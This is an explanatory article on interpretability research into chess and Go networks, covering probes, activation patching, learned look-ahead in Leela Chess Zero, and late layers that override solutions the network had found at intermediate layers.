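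The timing of the results makes it harder to connect the probes with the play. The program began to do better on the tests about halfway through training, before the probes became more accurate. Lovering and colleagues explain that the search discovered the winning replies first and the network then learned them from the search. If so, the program could play a concept correctly before the network represented it clearly. By the end of training, the network also passed many of the tests without search, so it must have learned something relevant, but the tests can't establish that it relied on the activations the probes read. Tomlin and colleagues credited an earlier workshop paper by the Hex team with making causal claims about how the network uses its representations, but success on both the probes and the tests is not enough to support such claims.

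### Changing the concept inside the network

A causal claim requires an intervention. One option is to edit the position, but McGrath and colleagues pointed out that this rarely changes just one concept. Suppose a white rook pins Black's queen to the king, so that the rook can capture the queen. Moving the queen out of danger also puts the king in check. The other option is to edit the activations directly, but the same researchers warned that this could put the network into a state that no real position produces, and that its output might then be meaningless.

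*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a case study from 2026, shows how easily the second kind of intervention can mislead. It tests whether the same 270-million-parameter transformer that Lomasov and colleagues used represents *absolute pins*, in which a piece can't legally move because its own king would be in check. A linear probe identified pins much better than all three baselines, which were the raw board, an untrained network and random labels. The researchers then calculated the average difference between the activations for positions with and without a pin. When they shifted the network's activations in the direction of this difference, its evaluations changed.

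The case study adds two controls, which many researchers would omit, to test whether the network uses its representation of pins. The first is a placebo, a direction for the broader concept of a king standing in line with an enemy queen, rook or bishop. The placebo direction is almost at right angles to the pin direction, so the two are distinct. Yet a shift along the placebo direction changed the evaluations more than a shift of the same size along the pin direction. Shifting along a random direction, the more usual control, would not have revealed this.

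The second control is to check the moves as well as the evaluations. The network rates each candidate move by placing its chance of winning in one of many narrow ranges, or buckets. The intervention often changed the bucket but rarely changed the recommended move. For example, if three moves were rated 62%, 55% and 40% and the intervention lowered each rating by five points, all three would change bucket but the first would still be rated highest.

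The shift also did not have its largest effect at the layer where the probe detected pins most accurately, in either this network or a smaller version with nine million parameters. Pins could still affect the network's play in a way this intervention missed, but a high probe score was a poor predictor of where, or whether, changing the activations would change the move.

Even when an intervention identifies an important part of a network, the analyst can mislabel it. Litman (2026), in *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork*, studied a small version of Maia-3, a network trained to imitate human players. He looked for the part that recognises a *knight fork*, in which a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. One *attention head*, a component that passes information between squares, looked like a fork detector. Ablating it lowered the network's score for forking moves by an average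 of 2.78, while ablating any other head in the same layer changed the score by no more than 0.14.

*Fork around and find out part 3* describes further tests that contradicted this. When a pawn forked the king and queen, ablating the head hardly changed the score (+0.10). Litman then tried knight moves that weren't forks. Without the head, good knight moves scored lower and bad ones scored higher, with the largest increase (0.78) for bad moves that attacked nothing. He now describes the head as an auditor of knight moves in general. The original ablation results were correct, but every position tested had a good knight move, so they could not show whether the head responded to forks specifically or to any good knight move.

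## Does a chess network look ahead inside a single evaluation?

Leela Chess Zero's policy network can play without search. A bot that plays this way has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far beyond most amateurs. It also solves puzzles in which the right move gives away a piece and makes sense only because of the checkmate that follows.

The network could do this by recognising patterns, since it may have learned in training that a certain move tends to win when the pieces stand in a certain way. Or it could use *look-ahead*, which means working out information about future moves and using it to choose the present one. *Search* also compares several lines of play. As with the Nim programs, we can't tell from a correct move which method the network used, so Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, recorded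 and changed the network's activations while it solved puzzles.

### A set of activations for each square

The Leela network in this study is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Language models, which are also transformers, divide text into short pieces called tokens and keep a separate set of activations for each token. Leela's network keeps a separate set for each of the board's 64 squares, with 768 activations per square at every layer.

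For each square, an attention head calculates 64 weights that add up to 1, one for every square of the board. It then collects information from the squares in proportion to their weights. One head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, and the network's 360 heads have about 1.5 million in total. The rest of each layer processes each square separately.

After the last layer, the policy network scores each possible move using only the activations of the square the piece leaves and the *target square*, where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers might similarly store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

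The network's training gives some reason to expect look-ahead. This version learned to predict the results of searches by an earlier Leela network. A search often selects a move because of what it finds several moves ahead, so a network that could anticipate those moves would make better predictions. But a large enough stock of patterns would also improve its predictions.

### A knight sacrifice on g6

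In the paper's main example, White checks the king on h8 by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the h-file. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, so the rook's move is the third.

They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move. Many of these don't require look-ahead, because the winning move is one a strong player would try anyway. To remove these, they discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's correct moves. They kept only puzzles in which the main network gave each of those moves at least 50%, because if it had failed, they wouldn't have known which wrong line to look for. They also required the opponent's first reply to be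 obvious enough for the small network to give it at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) were left.

### Activation patching, step by step

*Activation patching* replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input, to see how the output changes. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues did the following:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the right move.
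2. Make a small change to the position so that this move no longer works, run the network on the changed position, and save the activations.
3. Run the network on the original puzzle again, but at one layer overwrite the activations of one square with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and note how far the probability of the right move falls.
5. Repeat this for the other squares and layers.

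A large fall means that the network needed information from that square, at that layer, which differs between the two positions.

The result depends heavily on how the position is changed. If the two positions have little in common, nearly every square will seem to matter. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes for a typical puzzle, such as adding or removing a pawn, and used the small network again to choose among them. The change had to bring the main network's probability for the right move below 10% while hardly affecting the small network's probabilities. The experiment therefore focuses on abilities the main network has beyond those of the small one.

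In the example, the change was on h6. Anything standing there comes between a rook on h4 and the king on h8, so the checkmate fails. Patching h6 had the largest effect in the early layers, because at first the two positions differ only there. Patching g6 had the largest effect in the late layers, because the network calculates the score of the knight's move partly from g6. But in the middle layers, patching h4 had the largest effect. The two positions are identical on h4, so any difference in its activations must have come from elsewhere on the board.

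The same happened across the whole set of puzzles. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. Jenner and colleagues then excluded the changed square and the targets of the first and third moves, and took the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any of the other 61 squares. These effects averaged 0.55.

The log odds of a move with probability *p* are

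$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 50% has log odds of ln(1) = 0. Lowering them by 1.88 leaves odds of e^(−1.88), or about 0.153 to 1, and a probability of 0.153/1.153, or 13%. The effect in percentage points depends on where the probability starts:

| Probability before | After a fall of 0.55 | After a fall of 1.5 | After a fall of 1.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 18% | 13% |
| 90% | 84% | 67% | 58% |

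A move that falls from 90% to 58% is still the network's first choice. An average fall of 1.88 therefore shows that the information on the future square affects the network's output, but not that the network would play a different move without it.

### Tracing the information through the attention heads

If the network uses information on h4 to choose a move to g6, some part of the network must move that information from h4 to g6. When Jenner and colleagues patched one attention head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights was the one that moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

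Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. They tested this link by *ablation*, which sets part of a network to zero. Removing that single weight lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights all at once. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so the network must often work without this link.

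Other heads have weights that match the moves of one kind of piece. In a rook head, h4 exchanges information mainly with the squares that a rook on h4 could reach. Jenner and colleagues looked through examples and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. They suspected that the network uses these heads partly to work out what a piece could do after a future move.

To test this, the researchers took puzzles in which the winning line continues beyond the third move. They then blocked information from leaving the third move's target square, but only in the attention heads for the piece due to land there. For a rook going from d4 to h4, they would block the rook heads from taking information from h4 to any square except d4. The network could still represent the rook's move but not its consequences. In 60% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5.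 Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect.

This is the paper's most persuasive result, because which heads matter depends on which piece will later arrive at the square. But it doesn't specify an algorithm. The piece-movement heads probably have many simpler functions as well, and heads that Jenner and colleagues didn't identify may also carry information about future moves.

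They also trained a probe to find the third move's target square. Like an attention head, it compares the activations of two squares:

$$\text{score}(y) = (U h_y) \cdot (V h_1) + c$$

Here h₁ stands for the activations of the first move's target square and h_y for those of a candidate square *y*. Training fits U, V and c, and the probe predicts the square with the highest score. Using the activations after layer 12, the probe was right in 92% of puzzles, while a probe on an untrained network was right in 15%. This accuracy is possible only because the puzzles have one forced line that the network solves. If Black had several reasonable replies, there would be no single third move to predict.

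The selection of puzzles also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a piece there. In the other 17%, most of the effects were weaker, and removing the special weight in L12H12 mattered less than removing the other 4,095 weights. In a 2024 post with the same title as the paper, Jenner wrote that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions. He also wrote that finding evidence of look-ahead had been surprisingly easy, but that the project had made little progress in understanding how Leela works.

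Look-ahead also does not guarantee the right move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports the same signs of look-ahead in 8,648 puzzles that the network solves at an intermediate layer but gets wrong in its output.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by the squares where successive moves land, giving each new square the next number. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands somewhere else. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. L12H12, the head that Jenner and colleagues singled out, was the most important head in 112 puzzles, but no head had a strong effect in 123 puzzles. L12H12 therefore seems to be specialised for a sacrifice followed by a move elsewhere.

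Cruz also studied longer lines. In 11223 puzzles, the first two moves land on one square, the next two on another, and the fifth on a third. Patching the fifth move's target square had a strong effect in these puzzles, but hardly any in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. The third move showed the same pattern. Its target square mattered most when the two moves before it shared a target, and least when it landed on the target of the move just before it. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network handles nearer and more distant moves by similar means. The seventh move, which is the solver's fourth, seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. A probe for its target square had low accuracy, though higher than that of a probe on an untrained network.

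The opponent's moves are harder to account for. When they land on squares that no other move in the line uses, patching those squares has no significant effect, although probes can read some information about the moves. A program that plays out a line in order has to represent the opponent's reply before it can reach its own next move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be too obvious to matter here, or that hiding the best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

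The evidence so far concerns one line of play. To look for evidence of search, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, A and B, where the network gave the first move of each a probability of about a half. Patching the square of B's third move often raised the probability of A's first move, and vice versa. Cruz concludes that the network considers both lines.

That seems right, but it is weak evidence that the network compares moves A and B. The probabilities of all the moves add up to 100%, so anything that lowers B's probability tends to raise A's, even if the network calculates their scores separately. In puzzles where both lines were of the 112 type, L12H12 appeared to carry information along each line independently. The comparison might therefore happen only at the output, where the move with the higher score is chosen. Cruz also acknowledges that these experiments can't distinguish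 planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Stronger play and deeper layers

A stronger player may look further ahead, and a network may need more layers to do so. Part of this can be tested in Maia-3, the network in which Litman found the supposed fork detector, because one of its inputs is the Elo rating of the players it is to imitate. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, could therefore vary the network's skill without changing its weights.

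Litman used a version with eight layers of 16 heads. He took positions containing a fork, ablated each head in turn, and measured how much the forking move's score changed. He repeated this at every rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100. To summarise where the important heads were, he averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting each by the size of the head's effect. For example, if heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and heads in layer 6 a total effect of 1, the average is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1)/4 = 3. If the effect in layer 6 grows to 3, the average rises to 4.

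For knight forks, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper between the lowest and highest ratings. For pawn, bishop and rook forks, it moved 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper, and for all four pieces it rose with each increase in rating. One head in layer 2 contributed roughly the same amount at all ratings. In knight forks, the contributions of a head in layer 5 and another in layer 7 grew by a factor of four to eight, until together they accounted for 30% of the total effect. At higher ratings, the network therefore seems to keep the earlier processing and add later processing to it.

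Litman also edited the positions so that the same knight move attacked only the king or only the queen. The shifts were 0.40 and 0.34 layers, a total of 0.74, compared with 0.86 for a full fork in the same comparison. This fits the idea that the network treats a fork as more than two separate attacks, though the average shifts for separate attacks need not sum to the average for a fork.

Blunders also moved deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even as they became less probable, so the shift was not just a sign of growing confidence in the right move. Litman compares the overall trend with research showing that human experts plan further ahead than weaker players. But longer checkmates did not shift more than short ones, as they should have if later layers meant longer look-ahead. Measured against the best alternative move in the same position, the shift was 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for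 mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, with overlapping margins of error.

### Reading a ladder without playing it out

Ladders in Go are a good test of look-ahead because they can last for dozens of moves, nearly all of them forced. The attacker threatens capture, the defender extends the threatened group by one stone, and the pattern repeats as the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. The defender loses the whole group if the ladder reaches the edge, but the group usually escapes if the ladder first runs into one of the defender's stones, called a *ladder breaker*. Beginners learn to follow the diagonal by eye instead of imagining every move.

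Haoxing Du studied how Leela Zero's policy network handles ladders, using 50 pairs of positions that differed in whether there was a breaker. The network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then patched activations from the position with a breaker into the network's run on the position without one. Patching channel 118 alone in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the change in log probability, enough to lower the move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most influential channel produced 15.7% of the change.

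In each of Leela Zero's layers, information can travel at most two points across the board. In one of Du's examples, a breaker therefore takes at least four layers to affect the move at the start of the ladder. Channel 118 responds almost as soon as that is possible, which is too early for the network to have played out a long ladder move by move. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy changed completely but channel 118 hardly changed. The channel therefore seems to register whether a stone lies in a certain direction, and other parts of the network must determine whether this matters.

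Ladders running in other directions appear to have indicators of their own. The network was also much worse at judging ladders that had already run unusually short or long distances, and Du suspected that the long ones are rare in training games. This looks more like a set of learned shortcuts than a general method of reading ahead. Yet channel 118 gives the network accurate and useful information about events many moves later. Du could not fully explain how the channel forms. The 154 combinations of layer and channel that seemed most important to it reproduced only about 40% of its effect.

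### Look-ahead or elaborate pattern recognition?

If look-ahead only means using information about future moves, the patching experiments are good evidence that Leela's network does it in the selected puzzles. The dispute is over the stronger claim that the network has a general procedure for following moves and judging the resulting positions.

A critic commenting on Jenner's post argued that the network could instead have learned patterns that span several moves. It might first learn that a knight move to g6 is promising when the enemy king is on h8, White covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. Later it would learn that the move fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network that worked this way would also need information about h4, so patching h4 would spoil its answer too. In the critic's view, the experiments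 show that the network contains this information but don't show how it was computed.

Jenner replied that there is no sharp line between the two. A network's pattern might apply only to these exact squares, or also to the other side of the board, or to any piece that lands on g6, or to checkmates by a rook in general. Each broader version is less like a list of memorised positions and more like an algorithm. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, citing the attention heads as evidence of mechanisms that serve many different positions. Cruz's finding that the third and fifth moves follow the same rule supports his view. The critic answered that even a broad pattern is still a pattern, whereas someone who calculates can find a combination unlike any they have seen.

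Jenner and the critic agree that the network's behaviour in unfamiliar cases matters. The critic proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced checkmate, while leaving one tactic out of the checkmate examples. A network that looks ahead could still find the checkmate by following the moves it has learned, but one that relies on patterns would not have learned to connect this tactic with checkmate. Jenner expected either kind of network to succeed if the omitted tactic was narrow, because the two predictions would share most of the network, so success would not show whether the network looks ahead.

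The critic later gave Leela's network 1,895 composed chess problems, which look less like ordinary games and have only one winning move each. The network chose that move in just over half of them, but it did better on longer checkmates than on shorter ones, the opposite of what we would expect if it were calculating. It also gave White only about a 40% chance of winning in the checkmate problems it solved, against about 30% in those it failed, whereas a player who had seen the checkmate would have been certain of winning. Jenner thought these problems were too hard, and that the network often chose the right first move only because it looked natural. This is plausible, since the critic had not removed problems that a weak network could solve. But this explanation also implies that the network can solve many hard problems without look-ahead, and Jenner said look-ahead might account for only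 a small part of Leela's strength.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's moves. They first removed from the training data every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens. On puzzles of the removed kind, 99.6% of the network's moves were legal and 67.7% matched Stockfish's first choice, compared with 100% and 70.5% on familiar puzzles. On artificial boards with up to four white rooks and fifteen white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's.

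Neither result settles whether the network looks ahead. An extra queen may leave a familiar tactic intact, so a network that relied on patterns could pass the first test. The crowded boards are so strange that a network with a sound method of looking ahead might still fail the second by misjudging the positions it reached. Matching Stockfish's first choice is also a harsh standard when many moves win.

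A better test would combine this control over training with the experiments on attention heads. Researchers could remove one mating pattern, including its mirror images, from a network's training data, then give the network puzzles that require that pattern. If the network found the mates, and blocking the heads for the mating piece spoiled its answers as it does in familiar puzzles, memory of the pattern could not explain its success. If it failed these puzzles but still solved similarly difficult ones with patterns it had seen, the critic's account would look more likely.

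## Can a network find the right move and still play another?

Jenner and colleagues searched for look-ahead in puzzles that Leela's network solves, so their results don't show whether a network always plays a winning line it has found. Sandmann and colleagues studied the same network and found thousands of puzzles in which it ranks the winning move first partway through the computation but not at the end.

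### Reading a move from an unfinished computation

Their main tool was the *logit lens*, which shows the move a network would choose if it stopped at an intermediate layer. A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it for language models in 2020. It works because each layer of a transformer calculates a correction and adds it to the activations it received. The activations after layer 5 therefore have the same format as those after the last layer, so an analyst can pass them directly to the final step, which scores the moves. This is equivalent to running the whole network without the later layers' corrections.

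Leela's design makes this harder. In most current language models, a correction F changes the activations h like this:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F(N(h))$$

In Leela's network, the order is different:

$$h_{\text{new}} = N(\alpha h + F(h))$$

N stands for *normalisation*, which shifts and rescales the activations to a standard average and spread, then multiplies each one by a factor learned in training. The constant α is about 2.34. In the first formula, N affects only the copy of the activations passed to F. In the second, it changes the running total itself, twice in each of the 15 layers. An activation whose factor is 2 in three successive normalisations ends up roughly eight times as large, relative to one whose factor is 1. The final step was trained on activations that had gone through all 30 normalisations, so applying it to those from layer 5 would give misleading results.

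Sandmann and colleagues solved this by setting F to zero in the later layers and keeping the normalisations. They also removed the constants that each normalisation adds, although keeping them changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. They decided against a variant called the tuned lens, which trains a small translator for each layer to reproduce the network's final output. They wanted to study disagreements between a layer and the output, which such a translator learns to remove.

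The network never plays the moves the lens reads from its intermediate layers, so these moves could have been meaningless. To check, Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament in which each player made the first-choice moves of a different layer. Every pair played 400 games. Layers are numbered from 0, so the last of the 15 is layer 14.

| Move read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
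| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

The moves get better in later layers, so the lens is detecting something related to chess skill. Playing strength rises unevenly, by less than 100 rating points between layers 5 and 10 and by almost 600 in the last layer alone. With that lead, the full network should score about 97% against the player that stops at layer 13.

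Until about layer 12, the intermediate layers rank the moves very differently from the final layer, but their probabilities are about as concentrated on a few moves as the final layer's. So the layers mostly reorder the moves instead of gradually concentrating probability on one.

In one puzzle that the network solves, Black gives up a knight on g3 and then mates by playing a rook to h6. Before the first layer, the lens favours queen moves, and in the early layers it mostly favours captures. The knight move first takes the lead at layer 6, with 27%. Layers 9 and 10 then favour a queen check that loses the queen, and layer 12 gives 52% to the mating rook move, played too early. The knight move regains the lead at layer 13, with 49%, and reaches 88% in the output.

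### A mate in two, found and lost

In another mate in two, the last layers do the reverse. Black's queen captures on f1 with check, White's king takes the queen, and Black's rook mates on d1. These are the probabilities that the lens reads for four of Black's moves:

| Read after | Queen takes on f1 (wins) | Queen takes on h2 | Queen to d7 | Queen to c8 (played) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
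| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 7.4% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (output) | 5.8% | 0.2% | 24.7% | 37.0% |

The network retreats its queen to c8, which leaves Black almost five pawns behind according to Stockfish.

The early layers give high probabilities to several queen captures, including the winning one, so the high figure after layer 0 isn't evidence that the network has found the mate. At layer 12, by contrast, the winning capture rises to 88% while the capture on h2 falls to 3%. This layer also contains L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the square of the third move (here d1) to the square of the first (f1). When Sandmann and colleagues removed the one attention weight that links these two squares, the winning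 move's final probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. Some of the probability that the winning move keeps in the output therefore depends on information about the mate.

The value network also misses the win in the puzzle position, where it gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning. It gives Black a 99.8% chance once the queen has captured on f1, but that is a different position, so the higher figure doesn't show that the network had detected the win when it chose the wrong move.

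### How common forgotten puzzles are

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the right move is the first choice at some intermediate layer but not in the output. They searched about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, using filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues to remove puzzles that a weak network could solve. They also kept only puzzles where the network gave more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that passed the same kind of filter. Using the lens, they also found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they tried, including smaller ones.

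The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, but the link between sacrifices and forgetting is weaker than this suggests, because the filters also favour sacrifices in solved puzzles. The network's replacement moves are more revealing. It plays a quiet move in 68.3% of forgotten puzzles, although the right first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3%.

Across these puzzles, the value network's average estimate of the solver's winning chances is 21.6% before the right move and 75.6% after it. The first figure is consistent with the moves the policy network is likely to play. Averaging the value network's estimates after each legal move, weighted by the policy network's probabilities, gives 23.0%. More than half of that comes from the right move, to which the policy network gives an average probability of 17%.

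### Does look-ahead still work in these puzzles?

Some puzzles will count as forgotten through luck, because the right move has many chances to come first under the lens and early layers favour captures. The intermediate layers may therefore never have computed the solution. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles.

Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect on the right move. Look-ahead was counted as present if this effect was larger than 95% of the effects of patching a random square, which was true in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles that could be tested. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy on these puzzles, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Part of that gap may be unrelated to look-ahead, because probes on an untrained network also did worse on forgotten puzzles.

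In 61.6% of puzzles, removing the special weight in L12H12 had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights. Two of the four other heads taken from Cruz showed a similar pattern, and the remaining two had no visible effect.

These results establish that the information is there and affects the output, but they don't establish that the intermediate layers needed it to find the right move. For that, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move was still first after layer 13. They removed the link in L12H12 and read the move at layer 13 again:

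| What they removed | Right move no longer first |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead weight in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| The other 4,095 weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The look-ahead weights in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The largest other weight in each of these two heads | 7.5% |

This is the strongest answer to the sceptic, since a move found by luck or by a simple bias towards captures would not depend so much on one link between two particular squares. But the right move still ranked first in more than half of these puzzles with both links removed, which limits the claim. Sandmann and colleagues point out that information about the future move may have reached the first move's square by another route, so they treat the figures as lower bounds. The intermediate layers could also have solved some of those puzzles without look-ahead.

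### A late shift towards safe moves

If look-ahead works in forgotten puzzles, something else must lower the right move's probability. The quiet replacements suggested to Sandmann and colleagues that the late layers favour safe play. To measure this, they used concepts from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, such as king safety and threats. For each concept c they calculated a layer's *concept preference*:

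$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

Here s is the current position, s_m is the position after move *m*, and π_ℓ(m) is the lens's probability for that move at layer ℓ. The formula gives the average change in the concept if we choose a move at random according to the layer's probabilities.

Suppose a position has two legal moves, a sacrifice that lowers the player's king safety by 40 points and a retreat that raises it by 10. A layer that gives the sacrifice a probability of 80% has a preference of 0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × 10 = −30. If a later layer gives it only 10%, the preference is 0.1 × (−40) + 0.9 × 10 = +5, so the later layer's choices are safer.

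Sandmann and colleagues averaged these preferences over 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. From about layer 11, this preference weakens, and the layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

This is a behavioural analysis that treats each layer as a separate player. Its results don't require the network to represent king safety, and Stockfish's concepts are only proxies for whatever the network computes. Those concepts also describe the position immediately after a move, so they don't capture how a sacrifice can make the king safe by ending the game. The late layers are also much stronger players, and may play safer moves simply because those moves are usually better. The shift could therefore accompany the forgetting without causing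 it.

### Steering the network away from safe play

To test for a cause, Sandmann and colleagues used *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the network's choices one way:

$$h' = h + \alpha L v$$

In this formula, v is a direction of length 1, L is the average length of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength of the push, with negative values reversing it. This α is unrelated to the α in Leela's layers. To find v for a concept, they calculated which small change to the activations would most increase the full network's preference for that concept. They averaged this change over all 64 squares and 10,000 positions from engine games, and added the resulting 768 numbers to every square. Because the same direction applies to every position, it can't contain the solution to any particular puzzle.

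They tested the method on 10,000 ordinary Lichess puzzles, of which the unsteered network solves 88.6%. Because one of the many combinations of concept, layer and strength might do well by chance, they selected the strength on a random half of the puzzles, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. The best result came from steering the network at layer 13 to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, which raised the share of puzzles solved to 92.4%. Random directions, tested in the same way, did much worse.

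With this steering at α = −0.5, the network solved 519 puzzles that it had previously got wrong and failed 129 that it had previously got right. Sandmann and colleagues then applied the same setting to their large collection of forgotten puzzles, leaving out the few that were also among the 10,000, and the network solved 71.7% of them.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the forgetting, but nearly half of the puzzles gained by steering had no earlier solution to restore. Among the 10,000 puzzles, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones and solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply about 280 and 240 puzzles respectively. Steering did help a larger share of the forgotten puzzles, as expected if it weakens an override, but they may also have been easier to recover because the right move was already a serious candidate.

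Steering might also work just by favouring captures and checks, which are usually right in puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues measured how closely each concept was linked to captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts with closer links tended to steer better. But three of the four safety concepts (the opponent's threats, the player's own threats and the exposure of the enemy king) steered better than those links predicted. The fourth, the player's own king safety, steered only slightly better than predicted and helped only in the last layers.

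When steered at layer 2 towards exposing the enemy king, the network solved 92.1% of the puzzles. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this steering recovered, the right move's probability stayed close to its usual course through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared only in the last layer. The early steering therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the last layer's override of the right move.

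This does not make the steered network a better chess player. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices or forcing moves, which are much rarer in ordinary games. Even on the puzzles, steering the network toward bolder moves made it fail 129 that it had solved before.

### Why training did not prevent it

The policy network learns to match the results of searches. If those searches also preferred safe moves in these positions, the network would only be doing what it was trained to do. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running Leela's training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. These positions most likely never came up in training, but if they had, the training objective would have favoured the solution.

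The last layer makes sense as a bargain struck over all the positions in training. Sandmann and colleagues calculated the training error, which measures how badly the network's probabilities match those from the search:

| | Error after layer 13 | Error in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 1.716 | 2.223 |
| Solved puzzles | 1.026 | 0.523 |

The last layer raises the average error by about 0.5 on forgotten puzzles and lowers it by about 0.5 on solved ones. Training favours this trade-off as long as positions like the solved puzzles are more common, and in ordinary games they probably are by a wide margin. Deleting the last layer would therefore be a poor way to fix the forgotten puzzles, and in the tournament it lowered the network's rating by almost 600 Elo points.

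When Leela plays normally, its search corrects most of these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues gave the engine different amounts of search and compared its usual policy with the one that the lens reads after layer 13:

| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles solved, usual policy | Forgotten puzzles solved, layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
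| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The mate in two shows how search does this. Under the AlphaGo Zero selection rule, with c = 1 and unvisited moves scored as 0, the first three visits go to the moves with the highest priors, which are the queen's retreats to c8 and d7 and a rook move to d7. Each returns a value close to −1. The fourth visit goes to the capture on f1, which returns almost 1, so the fifth goes there too and makes it the most visited move. Leela scores unvisited moves below 0 and may need more visits. With either scoring, the search can come to prefer the capture only because the value network correctly evaluates the position after it. In most of the 49 puzzles where the training search failed, the value network rated the position after the solution as lost.

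### What the moves and the mechanism each predict

The experiments on activations show that in many puzzles where the network misses a mate in two that starts with a queen sacrifice, it still represents the winning line, and some of its intermediate choices depend on that line. An analyst who saw only the retreat to c8 would probably conclude that the network can't find such mates, and would seem to have confirmation if it made the same mistake in thousands of similar puzzles.

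A behavioural analysis would reveal more if it recorded more than the chosen move. The network's output still gives the winning capture a probability of 5.8%, compared with about 0.2% for each of the queen's captures on h2 and g3. An analyst could also play the capture for the network and find that the network then gives mate. These results would suggest that the network has some information about the mate, but not that an earlier layer had ranked the capture first.

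Knowing only about the look-ahead mechanism leads to the opposite mistake. An analyst who patched d1, found a large effect and traced the information through L12H12 to f1 would expect the network to capture on f1. That prediction would be wrong even if every step of the analysis were correct. The same mechanism operates in puzzles the network solves and in puzzles it forgets, so to predict the move, the analyst also has to know what the later layers do with the mechanism's result.

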